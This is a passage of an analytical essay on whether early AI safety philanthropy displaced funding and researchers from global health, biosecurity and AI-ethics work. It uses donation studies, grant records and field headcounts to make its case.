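A rise in total giving shows that the displacement share was below 1, but not how far below. If a household gave $100 to tornado relief and cut its gift to a malaria charity by $40, its tax return would show a $60 increase. The check on local charities would also miss the cut if the malaria charity was in another state. In an earlier version of the paper, Deryugina and Marx rejected substitution rates above 16%, but the accepted version omits that figure. The data cover only the 30% or so of households that itemise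 their deductions. These households tend to be richer and give most of the money individuals donate, so they are a better guide to large donors than the average household, but still a poor guide to billionaires.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) tracks which charities received the money, using daily records of 107,559 British donors who gave to more than 80,000 charities through special accounts between June 2009 and July 2014. During that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large relief charities, launched six national appeals. Over the twenty weeks after an appeal, gifts to the committee and its members ran about 71% above normal, and total giving rose by almost 7%. If all the extra relief money had come from other charities, their receipts would have fallen by 4.5%. The estimated fall was 0.8%, which is statistically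 indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, that estimate would mean just under a fifth of the extra relief money came from other charities.

The effect of disaster appeals on other charities changed over time. Those charities received 10% more than normal in the first five weeks and less in the next five. A study that stopped after a month would have suggested that the appeals help all charities. The average also doesn't show that health charities received about 5% less over the full twenty weeks.

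The result is less reassuring because donors can't withdraw what they have paid into these accounts. A larger gift during an appeal therefore comes either from a new deposit or from a balance that would have gone to some charity eventually. Scharf and colleagues found no further response after the twentieth week, but a balance can run down over years. A foundation's endowment works in much the same way on a far larger scale.

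Some evidence does point to displacement. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, found that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. Some of the missing political donations may only have been delayed, since six weeks is a short window. Many laboratory experiments also find that a gift to one charity reduces gifts to others, though Deryugina and Marx doubt that giving in the laboratory resembles ordinary giving. They quote a 2019 review that called the evidence "decidedly mixed".

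Scharf and colleagues built a model that helps to explain why the results vary. In it, people give for the satisfaction of giving, and an appeal makes each pound given to one cause more satisfying. What happens to the other causes depends on two numbers. One, σ, measures how readily the donor accepts the satisfaction of helping one cause in place of another. The other, |γ|, measures how strongly total giving responds when giving becomes more satisfying, and a value of 1 means that the total doesn't change. For a new cause that takes only a small part of a person's giving, and with σ above 1, their equations imply:

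**displacement share = (σ − |γ|) / (σ − 1)**

With σ at 3, the displacement share is 1 if |γ| is 1, one half if |γ| is 2, and 0 if |γ| is 3, so the fixed budget and the growing budget are two points on the same scale. Effective altruists choose between causes by comparing them, which should make σ large. A donor who has pledged exactly a tenth of their income has a |γ| of about 1 as long as they keep to the pledge. The model therefore puts AI safety's displacement share at roughly 1 for that donor. Most tornado donors are a poor guide to how such a donor behaves. Jeff Kaufman's point that the movement created new givers applies to people who hadn't yet pledged anything.

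### What it takes to move a researcher

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the competitions for this money to estimate how much funding it takes to get scientists to change direction. Myers measured how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic and recorded who applied. Scientists whose work is further from the topic have to change their research more, so the pattern of applications shows how much money makes up for a given amount of change.

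Scientists needed a great deal of money to change topics. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Myers (2019) wrote that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing research topic by 30%, which is more than any of the agency's common grants. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a fairly small shift at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. This money pays for research, so the funder gets more than the change of topic.

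Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but were rejected only because the agency's budget was tight. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the funder's topic, but both differences faded after four to five years. A single grant seems to shift a scientist's time to the new topic for a while, after which most of that time goes back to the old one.

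By this measure the early safety budget was tiny. Scott Alexander put the whole field's 2015 budget at under $5 million, about enough to shift one established biomedical scientist's research by a third. Moving a mathematician would surely have cost less, since there is no laboratory to re-equip. Even so, Myers's estimates suggest that early safety money mostly reached people who were already close to the subject or had no established career to give up. Funding a philosopher who already wrote about machine ethics took little away from other fields, and the philosopher might have done the same work without a grant. A student with no specialism was cheap to recruit, but the field they would otherwise have joined might have lost their whole career.

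Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, studied the effect of a very large new funder. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists hardly responds to pay in the short run, so much of any increase in spending just pays the same people more. Goolsbee tested this with American wage data and federal research budgets from 1968 to 1994. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained because defence projects competed for them, while mining and civil engineers did not. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without federal contracts had to pay the higher wages too, so they could afford less research of their own.

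Later work is more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, compared industries across rich countries, using changes in military research budgets to separate the effect of public money from other causes of industry growth. According to ITIF (2019), an American think tank on technology policy, they found that a 10% rise in public defence research raised private research spending by 4.3%. Goolsbee could still be right about wages, since higher pay would itself raise private spending. But if companies expand their research when the government does, it is hard to argue that public spending crowds them out. Goolsbee also accepted that subsidies can eventually draw more people into science, so the assumption of a fixed supply of scientists should become less accurate as new students graduate.

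Early safety research was never a large buyer in Goolsbee's sense, because a few dozen posts could not change the pay of machine learning researchers as a whole. Safety charities were probably more like the computer makers in his account, who had to match the wages that richer employers had set. The fixed-supply model still applies to each person hired. If a safety institute recruits a programmer from a software company, the company will usually hire a replacement, who leaves a vacancy somewhere else. If the number of programmers is fixed, this chain ends in a job that nobody fills, probably one of the less valuable ones. The loss is larger if the recruit had a rare skill that no replacement could offer.

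### COVID-19 and the rest of biomedicine

Within a few months, the COVID-19 pandemic created new competition for limited research money and researchers. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) compared 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. It ranked about 28,000 subject headings by how often their 2020 papers also dealt with COVID-19. Output rose about 6.5-fold under the most closely related headings and fell by 10% to 12% under unrelated ones. Publications on clinical trials fell by 24%. COVID-related papers often listed grants from before 2019, so researchers were using money awarded for other purposes to study the virus.

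Riccaboni and Verginer attributed the fall to displacement, but their design gives better evidence for the surge in COVID research, which they measured by comparing related with unrelated headings. Their evidence for the fall is only a before-and-after comparison, and the pandemic disrupted research in many ways besides drawing researchers to a new topic. *Collateral damage* compares medical with non-medical subjects and finds that publication rates dropped by similar amounts in both. Researchers outside medicine had much less reason to switch to the virus, so the general disruption probably caused a good part of the decline.

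Other counts show no overall fall in non-COVID papers. *One-Year In* (2022) reports that non-COVID output grew from 2019 to 2020 in most life and health sciences. In agricultural and biological sciences, it rose from 37,527 papers to 38,366. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) also reports more non-COVID articles in 2020 than in the year before. Scientists who worked on the virus published many more papers than in 2019, and other scientists published about as many as before. *Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), an early study, found that non-COVID papers were not increasing and were taking longer to be accepted.

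Part of the disagreement probably comes from how papers are counted. Riccaboni and Verginer's analysis gives a rare subject heading the same weight as a common one, so the average number of papers per heading can fall while the total number of papers grows. Journals also rushed COVID papers into print, so some of the missing work on other subjects was only late. But a project that nobody started in 2020 doesn't reduce the number of published papers until a year or more later.

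Counts of new clinical trials avoid most of these delays, because a trial is counted when it begins. Agarwal and Gaule's *What Drives Innovation?* (2021) found that nearly 40% more trials started worldwide in 2020 than in 2019, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2%. For every 100 trials in 2019, roughly 42 COVID trials began in 2020 and at most two other trials were lost, a displacement share below 5%. This assumes that the number of other trials would have stayed level. If it would have grown by 5%, the loss was seven trials and the share was about a sixth. Some trials that start also never finish, and Riccaboni and Verginer cite a report that 1,200 trials were suspended by July 2020.

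Biomedical research could evidently expand a great deal within a year, but it did so with public money and in an emergency that hardly anyone disputed. Early AI safety had neither advantage, and it was also too small for this method. A few dozen researchers would not visibly change publication counts whether they had abandoned valuable projects or none, so the lack of a visible drop in computer science or biosecurity is almost no evidence about the displacement share.

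### One fortune instead of many small gifts

The donors in these studies were thousands of households or public agencies, whereas early AI safety money came largely from a few people. The largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divided one fortune among many causes. Averaging over 100,000 donors smooths out individual habits, but with one dominant donor, the share of safety money that came at the expense of other causes depends on how a handful of people set their budgets.

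Suppose such a donor spends an extra $10 million on safety. On the fixed-budget model, other causes get $10 million less in grants than they otherwise would, though the cut may not come for years if the donor plans to give away the whole fortune. The money comes from whatever cause the donor ranks next, which may be pandemics rather than malaria, as Alexander suggested.

In the growing-budget model, the donor's other grants continue as planned and its total giving rises by $10 million. The comparison with disaster appeals is weakest here, because tornadoes and televised appeals caused people to give more, whereas a foundation's total can rise for reasons unrelated to the causes it funds. If it rises because the founder's shares went up, AI safety did not bring in the new money and may be displacing other uses of it.

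If the supply of researchers is fixed, funding a new cause should have little effect on the donor's other grants. It would instead raise pay for the same researchers or leave vacancies in neighbouring fields such as machine learning and biosecurity. The new cause can also take staff time from other work inside the foundation, where Holden Karnofsky considered senior staff time scarcer than money.

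How the foundation divides its money could matter more than all of this. If it sets a separate budget for each cause at the start of the year, an extra AI grant displaces only other AI grants until the foundation resets the budgets. Health then loses nothing in the short run, and how much it loses later depends on what the foundation decides when it resets them.

A change in safety spending unrelated to the donor's wealth or opinion of other causes would help distinguish the two budget models. A nearly ideal case would be a large safety grant that fell through at the last moment, for instance because a university withdrew. If the donor then gave the money to health or pandemic work, or raised later budgets for them, safety had been displacing those causes, but not if the donor simply gave less over their lifetime.

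Testing the fixed-supply model requires evidence about researchers as well as spending. If safety spending doubled while the number of researchers barely rose, most of the increase went into pay. Myers's comparison of winners and losers suggests that we could find out where the new researchers came from by following applicants who narrowly missed a safety grant or fellowship. What those applicants did next is the best available estimate of what the successful ones would have done without the award.

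## What grant records show about where the money came from

Open Philanthropy published most of its grants with dates and amounts, so anyone can check whether its other causes lost money as its safety grants grew. Its awards for technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. Estimates for the whole field are far smaller in some of those years because they count different things.

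| Year | Open Philanthropy's technical safety awards | Estimate for the whole field | What the field estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | none | $1.75 million | money spent |
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $3.3 million | money spent |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | money spent |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | $10.5 million | forecast of money spent |
| 2019 | – | $40 million | three-year average of awards, plus a guess for other donors |
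| 2021 | $81.7 million | – | – |

### Awards and spending

The field estimates up to 2017 come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). They are meant to count money in the year an organisation spent it, which can be well after the award. For the winners of Elon Musk's 2015 competition, the paper assumes no spending in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

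It is a coincidence that both columns show $6.6 million for 2016. Most of Open Philanthropy's total was the five-year grant to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, while the field's total was a year's spending by more than 50 organisations with safety programmes.

The gap is widest in 2017, when Open Philanthropy awarded $43.2 million and the whole field spent about $10 million. Of the $43.2 million, $30 million was a grant to OpenAI, payable at $10 million a year. The forecast that the field would spend $10.5 million dates from the month before that grant was announced, but including the grant would have changed the forecast little. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 of them at the end of 2016. By that method, which excludes work on building AI, OpenAI was spending at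 most $450,000 a year on safety. The other $13.2 million went to MIRI, university groups and others, and much of it was probably for several years' work, so it would not all have been spent in 2017.

The field grew between 2017 and 2019, but probably by much less than the fourfold rise suggested by two totals that people often compare. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the Centre's estimate for 2017 as about $9 million, and 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives $40 million for 2019. The 2019 figure is an average of Open Philanthropy's awards from 2017 to 2019, plus a rough guess for smaller donors. The OpenAI grant and the $55 million for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology come to $85 million, or about $28 million a year over three years. If the average includes both grants,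 they account for about 70% of the $40 million, and neither was mainly for technical safety research.

The 2021 peak has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it includes about $11 million for Russell's centre over five years. Cryptocurrency owners also made some very large gifts that year. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, and the Future of Life Institute received $665 million, about twice what McAleese counts as Open Philanthropy's safety grants across all years. McAleese left that gift out of his chart. An institute can spend a gift of that size over decades, and it would have dwarfed every other figure if counted in 2021.

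### The same donors' other grants

AI safety received a modest share of effective altruist funding in 2019. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists gave $416 million a year, including $185 million to global health, $55 million to farm animal welfare, $41 million to biosecurity and $40 million to reducing risks from AI. About $105 million of the global health money came from outside Open Philanthropy, mostly from donors who followed GiveWell's advice. Many of those donors would not fund the other causes, so their money was unlikely to have gone to AI safety instead.

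*Historical EA funding data* (2022) adds up public grant records since 2012 and finds $2.6 billion, about 63% of it for global health. Global health's share fell from nearly all of the money in 2012 to a projected 54% in 2022, but the amount it received rose. GiveWell alone raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021, the year Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants reached their early peak.

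The projected 54% for 2022 is the least reliable number in the series. The compiler estimated the full year from partial records and included the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor that collapsed with its parent company that November. Some of its grants were never paid or had to be returned to creditors, so the projection probably understated health's share. The summary also leaves out about 20% of Open Philanthropy's giving, such as its grants for criminal justice reform, and those programmes could have lost money to safety too.

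These totals rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that health charities received less each year as AI received more, but health funding may still have grown more slowly because of AI. Some influential people in the movement wanted health to have a much smaller share. At a 2020 meeting attended largely by staff of organisations concerned with the long-term future, participants thought AI should get 28% of the movement's money and labour and global poverty 9%. 80,000 Hours estimated the actual shares at 13% for AI and 30% for global poverty.

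The 80,000 Hours article describes a hope of closing that gap by expanding other causes, not necessarily by cutting health. Health had programmes ready to use more money, while those working on AI and several other causes were still training people and working out what to support. That helps explain why health kept its lead even though many of the movement's leaders thought it had too much. So the wish to move money away from health existed before 2022, even if the early records show little sign of such a shift.

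Farm animal welfare received more than AI in 2019, when its share of the total peaked at about 16%. The 2022 tally projected that its share would be only 5% that year. A reader of the tally pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made several large animal grants in 2021 that paid out over two or three years, so a low figure in 2022 did not necessarily mean that the charities had less to spend. New FTX money for other causes also lowered the percentage without taking money from animal charities.

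### A conclusion its author withdrew

Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update* (2025) shows how easily such records mislead. Rubens combined the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which gives mostly Jaan Tallinn's money) and others, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. Because the year was not over, Rubens had to estimate the remaining grants. GiveWell's list looked complete up to June, so Rubens doubled its total for the first half. The resulting chart showed total giving falling steadily since 2022 and health grants dropping sharply in 2025. Rubens concluded that AI and other long-term priorities were drawing money away from global health, and that the effect was now clearly visible.

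Readers then supplied missing data. GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. Open Philanthropy's list might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and the data left out two other large grantmakers, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. With these added, the overall decline disappeared and GiveWell's funding looked stable, though it wasn't growing as fast as the total. Rubens withdrew the conclusion. GiveWell went on to commit $418 million in 2025, which was more than the corrected figure and more than double the first estimate.

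The figures for the complete years didn't fit the original conclusion well either. Another reader calculated that between 2022 and 2024, grants fell by 9% for health, 13% for long-term and catastrophic risks, and 23% for animal welfare. Rubens answered that health had still lost the most dollars. Both were right, because health was by far the largest cause. But if long-term priorities had been taking money from other causes, their own grants should have grown.

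Labels in the records can be as misleading as delays. The downloaded list of Open Philanthropy's grants gave each grant a single label and filed some AI grants under "Longtermism", including one from March 2022 worth over $13 million. One reader of the 2022 tally found only $1.8 million labelled as AI among the funder's recent grants and inferred that FTX had given ten times as much. Totals for later years also depend on who counts. An outside tally of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants reached about $28 million for 2024, while the funder's own figure is $46 million.

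Because funders often publish grants late, a fall in the most recent year of a grant database is weak evidence of a cut. Comparisons between causes are even less reliable, because some funders publish more slowly than others. GiveWell's delays made health funding appear to fall, and Open Philanthropy's could just as easily have hidden a rise in AI spending.

Rubens's quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants suggested that AI had received more money than in the previous five years or so, while other catastrophic risks had received about the same. A reader found this hard to reconcile with the decline of the best-known organisations. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, had cut back drastically. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had shrunk, and the Future of Humanity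 Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money.

Rubens replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy and left out two other funders of such work. That could explain the discrepancy, or Open Philanthropy could have given the same total to different recipients. The report that organisations were shrinking comes from one comment, which gave no budgets, and the cuts came after the early period. These organisations are still the most likely place to find displacement, because they asked the same few donors for money as the AI safety groups did.

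### How one fortune becomes several budgets

A donor with a single fortune could rank every possible grant on one scale and fund the best. Open Philanthropy originally leaned towards that method, using a test it called the "last dollar". Under this test, a donor who plans to give everything away asks whether a grant would do more good than the last dollar they will ever spend. If it would, they make the grant now; otherwise they keep the money for something better.

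In January 2018 Open Philanthropy explained on its blog why it was no longer comparing causes on a single scale, using chickens as its main example. Suppose a campaign against cages improves a thousand years of hens' lives for each dollar, while GiveWell's charities improve one year of human life for $500. A donor who thinks there is an even chance that a hen matters 1% as much as a person, and an even chance that it doesn't matter at all, might use the average, 0.5%. Each dollar spent on hens would then be worth five human years, 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities. On a single scale, that donor would give nothing to global health, even if no money went to AI.

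Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money between "worldviews", or sets of beliefs about moral and factual questions that are hard to settle, because it didn't want to rely entirely on such a doubtful number. One worldview gave great weight to the long-term future, another focused on helping people alive now, and a third also counted animals. Each would have its own budget and its own last-dollar test. The long-term budgets together would probably get at least 50% of all available capital, and "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations, about 10%. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. Moskovitz and Tuna would have the final say.

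That December, *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky 2018) explained how the 10% worked. Half was a fixed 5% of each year's giving. The other half was a reserve that Good Ventures could spend quickly or slowly, depending on when GiveWell thought the money would do the most good. GiveWell aimed to use up the reserve within 15 years. In 2018, the formula produced $64 million for GiveWell's top charities.

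Under these rules, a larger AI grant mostly left less for other work in the long-term budgets, such as pandemic preparedness. Health and AI competed for money only when Open Philanthropy chose the percentages, and it planned to give more to worldviews with unusually good opportunities. Its enthusiasm for AI may therefore have helped the long-term budgets reach 50%.

### Health, later giving or unspent wealth

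The 2018 percentages allow a rough estimate of how much health charities lost. If Open Philanthropy had never funded AI safety, and had instead spread the $81.7 million it awarded for that work in 2021 over everything else in the planned proportions, GiveWell's charities would have received about a tenth, or $8 million. If Open Philanthropy had long-term budgets only because it believed in AI risk, and every other budget would have doubled without them, the charities would have received a fifth, or about $16 million. GiveWell raised $595 million that year, so the loss would have been between 1% and 3% of that amount. If the money had stayed in the long-term budgets, as the rules implied, the charities would have lost nothing.

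This calculation covers only grants through GiveWell. Open Philanthropy also funded medical research and policy work that helps the poor, and those programmes might have received some of the money if it had not gone to AI safety. The displacement share for global health as a whole could therefore be somewhat higher than the 0 to 0.2 for GiveWell's charities.

Biosecurity probably lost more, because it shared the long-term budgets with AI and had about the same amount of money in 2019. Redirecting half the AI grants would have raised its funding by about 50%. Open Philanthropy's staff would also have needed to find enough good projects, and the records don't show whether they could have. Scott Alexander's guess that safety donors would otherwise have funded work on pandemics or nuclear war fits how Open Philanthropy set its budgets.

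Early AI safety grants need not have taken money from other causes straight away, because the fortune was growing faster than Open Philanthropy was spending it. In 2018 its staff thought its yearly giving might not peak for another ten years or more. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was only then nearing the level of spending needed to give away the fortune. An article by 80,000 Hours described a funding "overhang" in effective altruism, because the money available had grown faster than the number of people able to put it to use.

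In the short run, a large part of the early safety money came from unspent wealth. If Open Philanthropy had turned down a safety grant in 2017, Good Ventures would probably have kept the money invested. The loss to later giving is larger than the grant, since a dollar invested at 7% a year grows to about $1.84 in nine years. If the percentages held, most of that loss would fall on the long-term budgets, which by then were paying for much larger AI safety programmes, so early safety grants may have mainly displaced later ones.

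These percentages changed in 2023, when the funder revised its priorities and expanded its work on catastrophic risks (Coefficient Giving, 2024). At about the same time, it raised the bar for its health grants, which it expresses as a multiple. The bar had been 1,000x in 2022–23, meaning a grant had to save a year of healthy life for $100 or less. In 2023 it rose to about 2,100x, or roughly $48 per healthy year, which excluded projects that would have qualified a year earlier.

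Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives three causes for the higher bar: falling assets, the discovery of better opportunities, and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". The third is displacement, although Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much it raised the bar or how much of the money went to AI. Alexander Berger wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation still faced some "zero-sum budget decisions" across worldviews and funds.

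All this happened after the early period, so it cannot show that health lost money before 2022, but it is evidence that separate budgets did not protect health permanently. The early grants had built up staff, recipients and a case for funding AI safety, which probably made it easier to give AI a larger share once Open Philanthropy reconsidered how to divide its money.

Displacement was most likely among small donors who had pledged a tenth of their income. McAleese estimates that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least that much, donated $22.7 million in 2021, and that about 10% went to charities concerned with the long-term future, including around $1 million a year for AI safety. Even if all the AI safety money would otherwise have gone to other charities, they lost about $1 million a year.

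### AI wealth and the $1 billion for GiveWell

Some of the money has since begun to move in the other direction. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The new sum nearly doubled what it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, and is about three times the total of the AI safety grants that McAleese attributes to Open Philanthropy.

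Coefficient Giving described the increase as a one-off surge, made mainly because it expected much more money later from Good Ventures and other donors. It thinks health funders do the most good by smoothing their spending over time, so that the best opportunities get money every year. If donations are about to rise sharply, funders who can already spend should do so now, while saving a life still costs comparatively little. Spending early also gives health organisations time to hire staff and expand before the rest of the money arrives.

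Coefficient Giving said much of this future money depended on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". It didn't name them, but AI companies are the obvious candidates. Four months earlier, Berger had written in his letter that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the company's first funding round in 2021.

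AI influenced the decision in a second way. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures think that AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for health charity. A donor who believes this should spend a fixed health budget sooner. Good Ventures had also long wanted to give faster. The stated reasons don't include cuts in government aid, although *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that about $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went to urgent needs those cuts had created.

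The extra money allowed less cost-effective projects to be funded. Coefficient Giving lowered its health bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x, where it had been in 2022–23. Earlier in the year, GiveWell had lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, which it expected to allow about $90 million in grants it might not otherwise have made. Both changes mean that more programmes get money and that an extra dollar does less good. If early safety grants did take money from the 2026 health budget, that money would have been spent under a lower bar than in 2024.

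Safety funding has repaid global health many times over, making the displacement share negative, only if the early grants helped create the wealth. Investors got their stakes in Anthropic by buying shares. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, and early safety grants supported OpenAI and other people in the same circles. No published evidence shows that Anthropic's founding depended on those grants, or that its founders would have been poorer or less generous without them. Able AI researchers would probably have done well from the boom anyway.

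In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced on its blog that any shares it obtained from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies would normally go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. That rule applies from 2026 on, so it isn't evidence of who should get credit for the grants made before 2022.

The expected surge in donations may also not happen. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving said its forecast multiplied three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share their owners would soon give away, and the share of those gifts that would go to global health. It thought the result was as likely to be far higher than expected as to be low or zero.

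OpenAI's foundation held about $130 billion in shares in 2025 but was giving away only $40.5 million that year, or 0.03% of their value, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). By March 2026 it had pledged $1 billion. Beaty (2026), reporting on the pledge for the Associated Press, noted that one of the people running the foundation's grants had previously led a similar portfolio at Coefficient Giving. The two organisations still set their budgets separately.

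Good Ventures raised this year's health spending because it expected to have more money in future years, so it evidently treats spending in different years as drawing on the same fortune. This supports the view that early safety grants reduced later giving more than they reduced other grants in the same year. The increase also suggests that the reduction was small, because a change in the price of a few volatile assets now affects Coefficient Giving's health budget more than ten years of safety grants could have.

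### Who pays for work on present-day harms

Other foundations were the main funders of work on bias, surveillance and similar harms. The Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation supported three small American organisations in this field: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. If safety work had drawn donors away from such groups, their grants might have shrunk after the spring of 2023, when warnings that AI could cause human extinction made headlines around the world.

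Some of the grants grew. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's yearly support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. MacArthur increased its two-year grant to AI for the People from $200,000 to $350,000 and gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000.

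The two foundations awarded these three organisations a total of $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. That 7% increase was smaller than the rise in American prices over the same two years. The 2023 list doesn't include a renewal of MacArthur's two-year, $1 million grant to Gebru's institute. Support neither collapsed nor grew much while interest in AI was soaring. The sample is too small to show much about the field, and because foundations often take months to decide on a grant, some of the 2023 money may have been planned before the headlines.

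The early years are more relevant to the claim that safety research took money from this work. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $210,000 in 2019 and $200,000 in 2020, when effective altruists were giving AI safety tens of millions of dollars a year. Critics are right that these organisations received much less. But neither Ford nor MacArthur was a main donor to safety research, and Open Philanthropy had judged that existing AI systems posed few risks, so it is hard to name a large safety grant that would otherwise have gone to one of these groups.

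Work on bias may also have lost potential donors. A newly rich technology executive who heard about extinction first might have funded safety research instead, and no list of grants to existing organisations would show that. The available records cover foundations that already cared about present-day harms, which were the donors least likely to switch.

Much larger sums for this work came after ChatGPT. On 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to efforts against AI's existing harms, without saying over how long. For comparison, McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety that year at about $46 million. The timing suggests that attention to extreme risks may have helped raise money for nearer ones, although ChatGPT had made both subjects prominent and could explain the pledge by itself.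 In October 2025 another group of ten foundations, which again included Ford and MacArthur, launched a programme called Humanity AI and promised it $500 million over five years.

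## What career data show about where the researchers came from

At the end of 2021, probably between 100 and 300 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety. How much other priorities lost depends on what those people would otherwise have done. The loss is much larger if they would have founded malaria charities than if they would have written advertising software. The large surveys recorded which causes people cared about and what had influenced them, but not which jobs they gave up, so their alternatives have to be inferred.

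### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (two half-time researchers count as one) and about 1,100 in 2025. About 300 did technical research in 2022. By 2025 roughly 600 did, and another 500 worked in governance, policy and advocacy. For each organisation he could find, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an "intuitive guess" at how many staff worked on safety.

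McAleese's figures are least reliable for the early years, because his model assigns each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since it opened. He put Google DeepMind's safety staff at 30, so the model includes 30 people there from the company's founding in 2010. They make up more than half of the model's 2015 total of about 50. A reader who had been in the field at the time remembered at most 30 people altogether, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. His total passes 100 in 2016, when OpenAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and several university groups are added with their 2025 staff.

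Other estimates put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. For 2022, 80,000 Hours also estimated a total of 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. McAleese's earlier figures were one of the three inputs to that estimate, so it doesn't independently support his. Until that December, 80,000 Hours had put the number at 300. It raised the figure after about two days of extra work on the estimate, not because it thought the field had grown. It guessed that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles.

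Some of the apparent jump between 2021 and 2022 is real, since fourteen of the technical organisations on McAleese's list opened in 2022. The rest probably comes from broader definitions.

The later count also depends on definitions. McAleese's list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, at 15 people each, although both work mainly on the effects AI is already having. Critics would say those 30 people belong to the field that lost out. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question. An academic thought the total was still too low because it missed people who do safety research at universities without calling it that.

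No one seems to have repeated the count in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published in 2025, puts the number working on major AI risks at "a few thousand". In March 2026, Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred at most. Her rough estimate is based on staffing at AI companies, so it probably leaves out most charities, universities and government institutes. Training programmes expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. The field could now plausibly draw many researchers away from a neighbouring one, but in 2021 it was perhaps a tenth of its present size.

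### The pools they could have drained

The early field was tiny next to machine learning. One estimate from 2022 put the number of researchers making AI more capable at over 100,000. McAleese thought this far too high, because few of those researchers push the field forward. Even if the true number was 10,000, about 200 safety researchers would have equalled 2% of it. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. These figures count postings rather than people, and most of the postings date from after the early period or call for less specialised skills, but they give an idea of how many employers were competing for the same graduates.

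Global health employs millions of people, so losing a few hundred would not noticeably change its headcount. But a few dozen able people could have made a difference in the small part of the field that effective altruists had built (charity evaluators and a few young charities).

AI ethics was also small, and ten more researchers would have been a large addition to an institute the size of AI Now. But there is little sign that safety researchers would otherwise have gone into AI ethics. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* asked effective altruists to rate a list of causes and let them add their own. Algorithmic bias was not among the listed causes or the common additions. A very small share of those who added a cause wrote in racial or gender inequality, which was the closest match. People outside the movement may have had different second choices, but critics said the recruiting happened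 within it.

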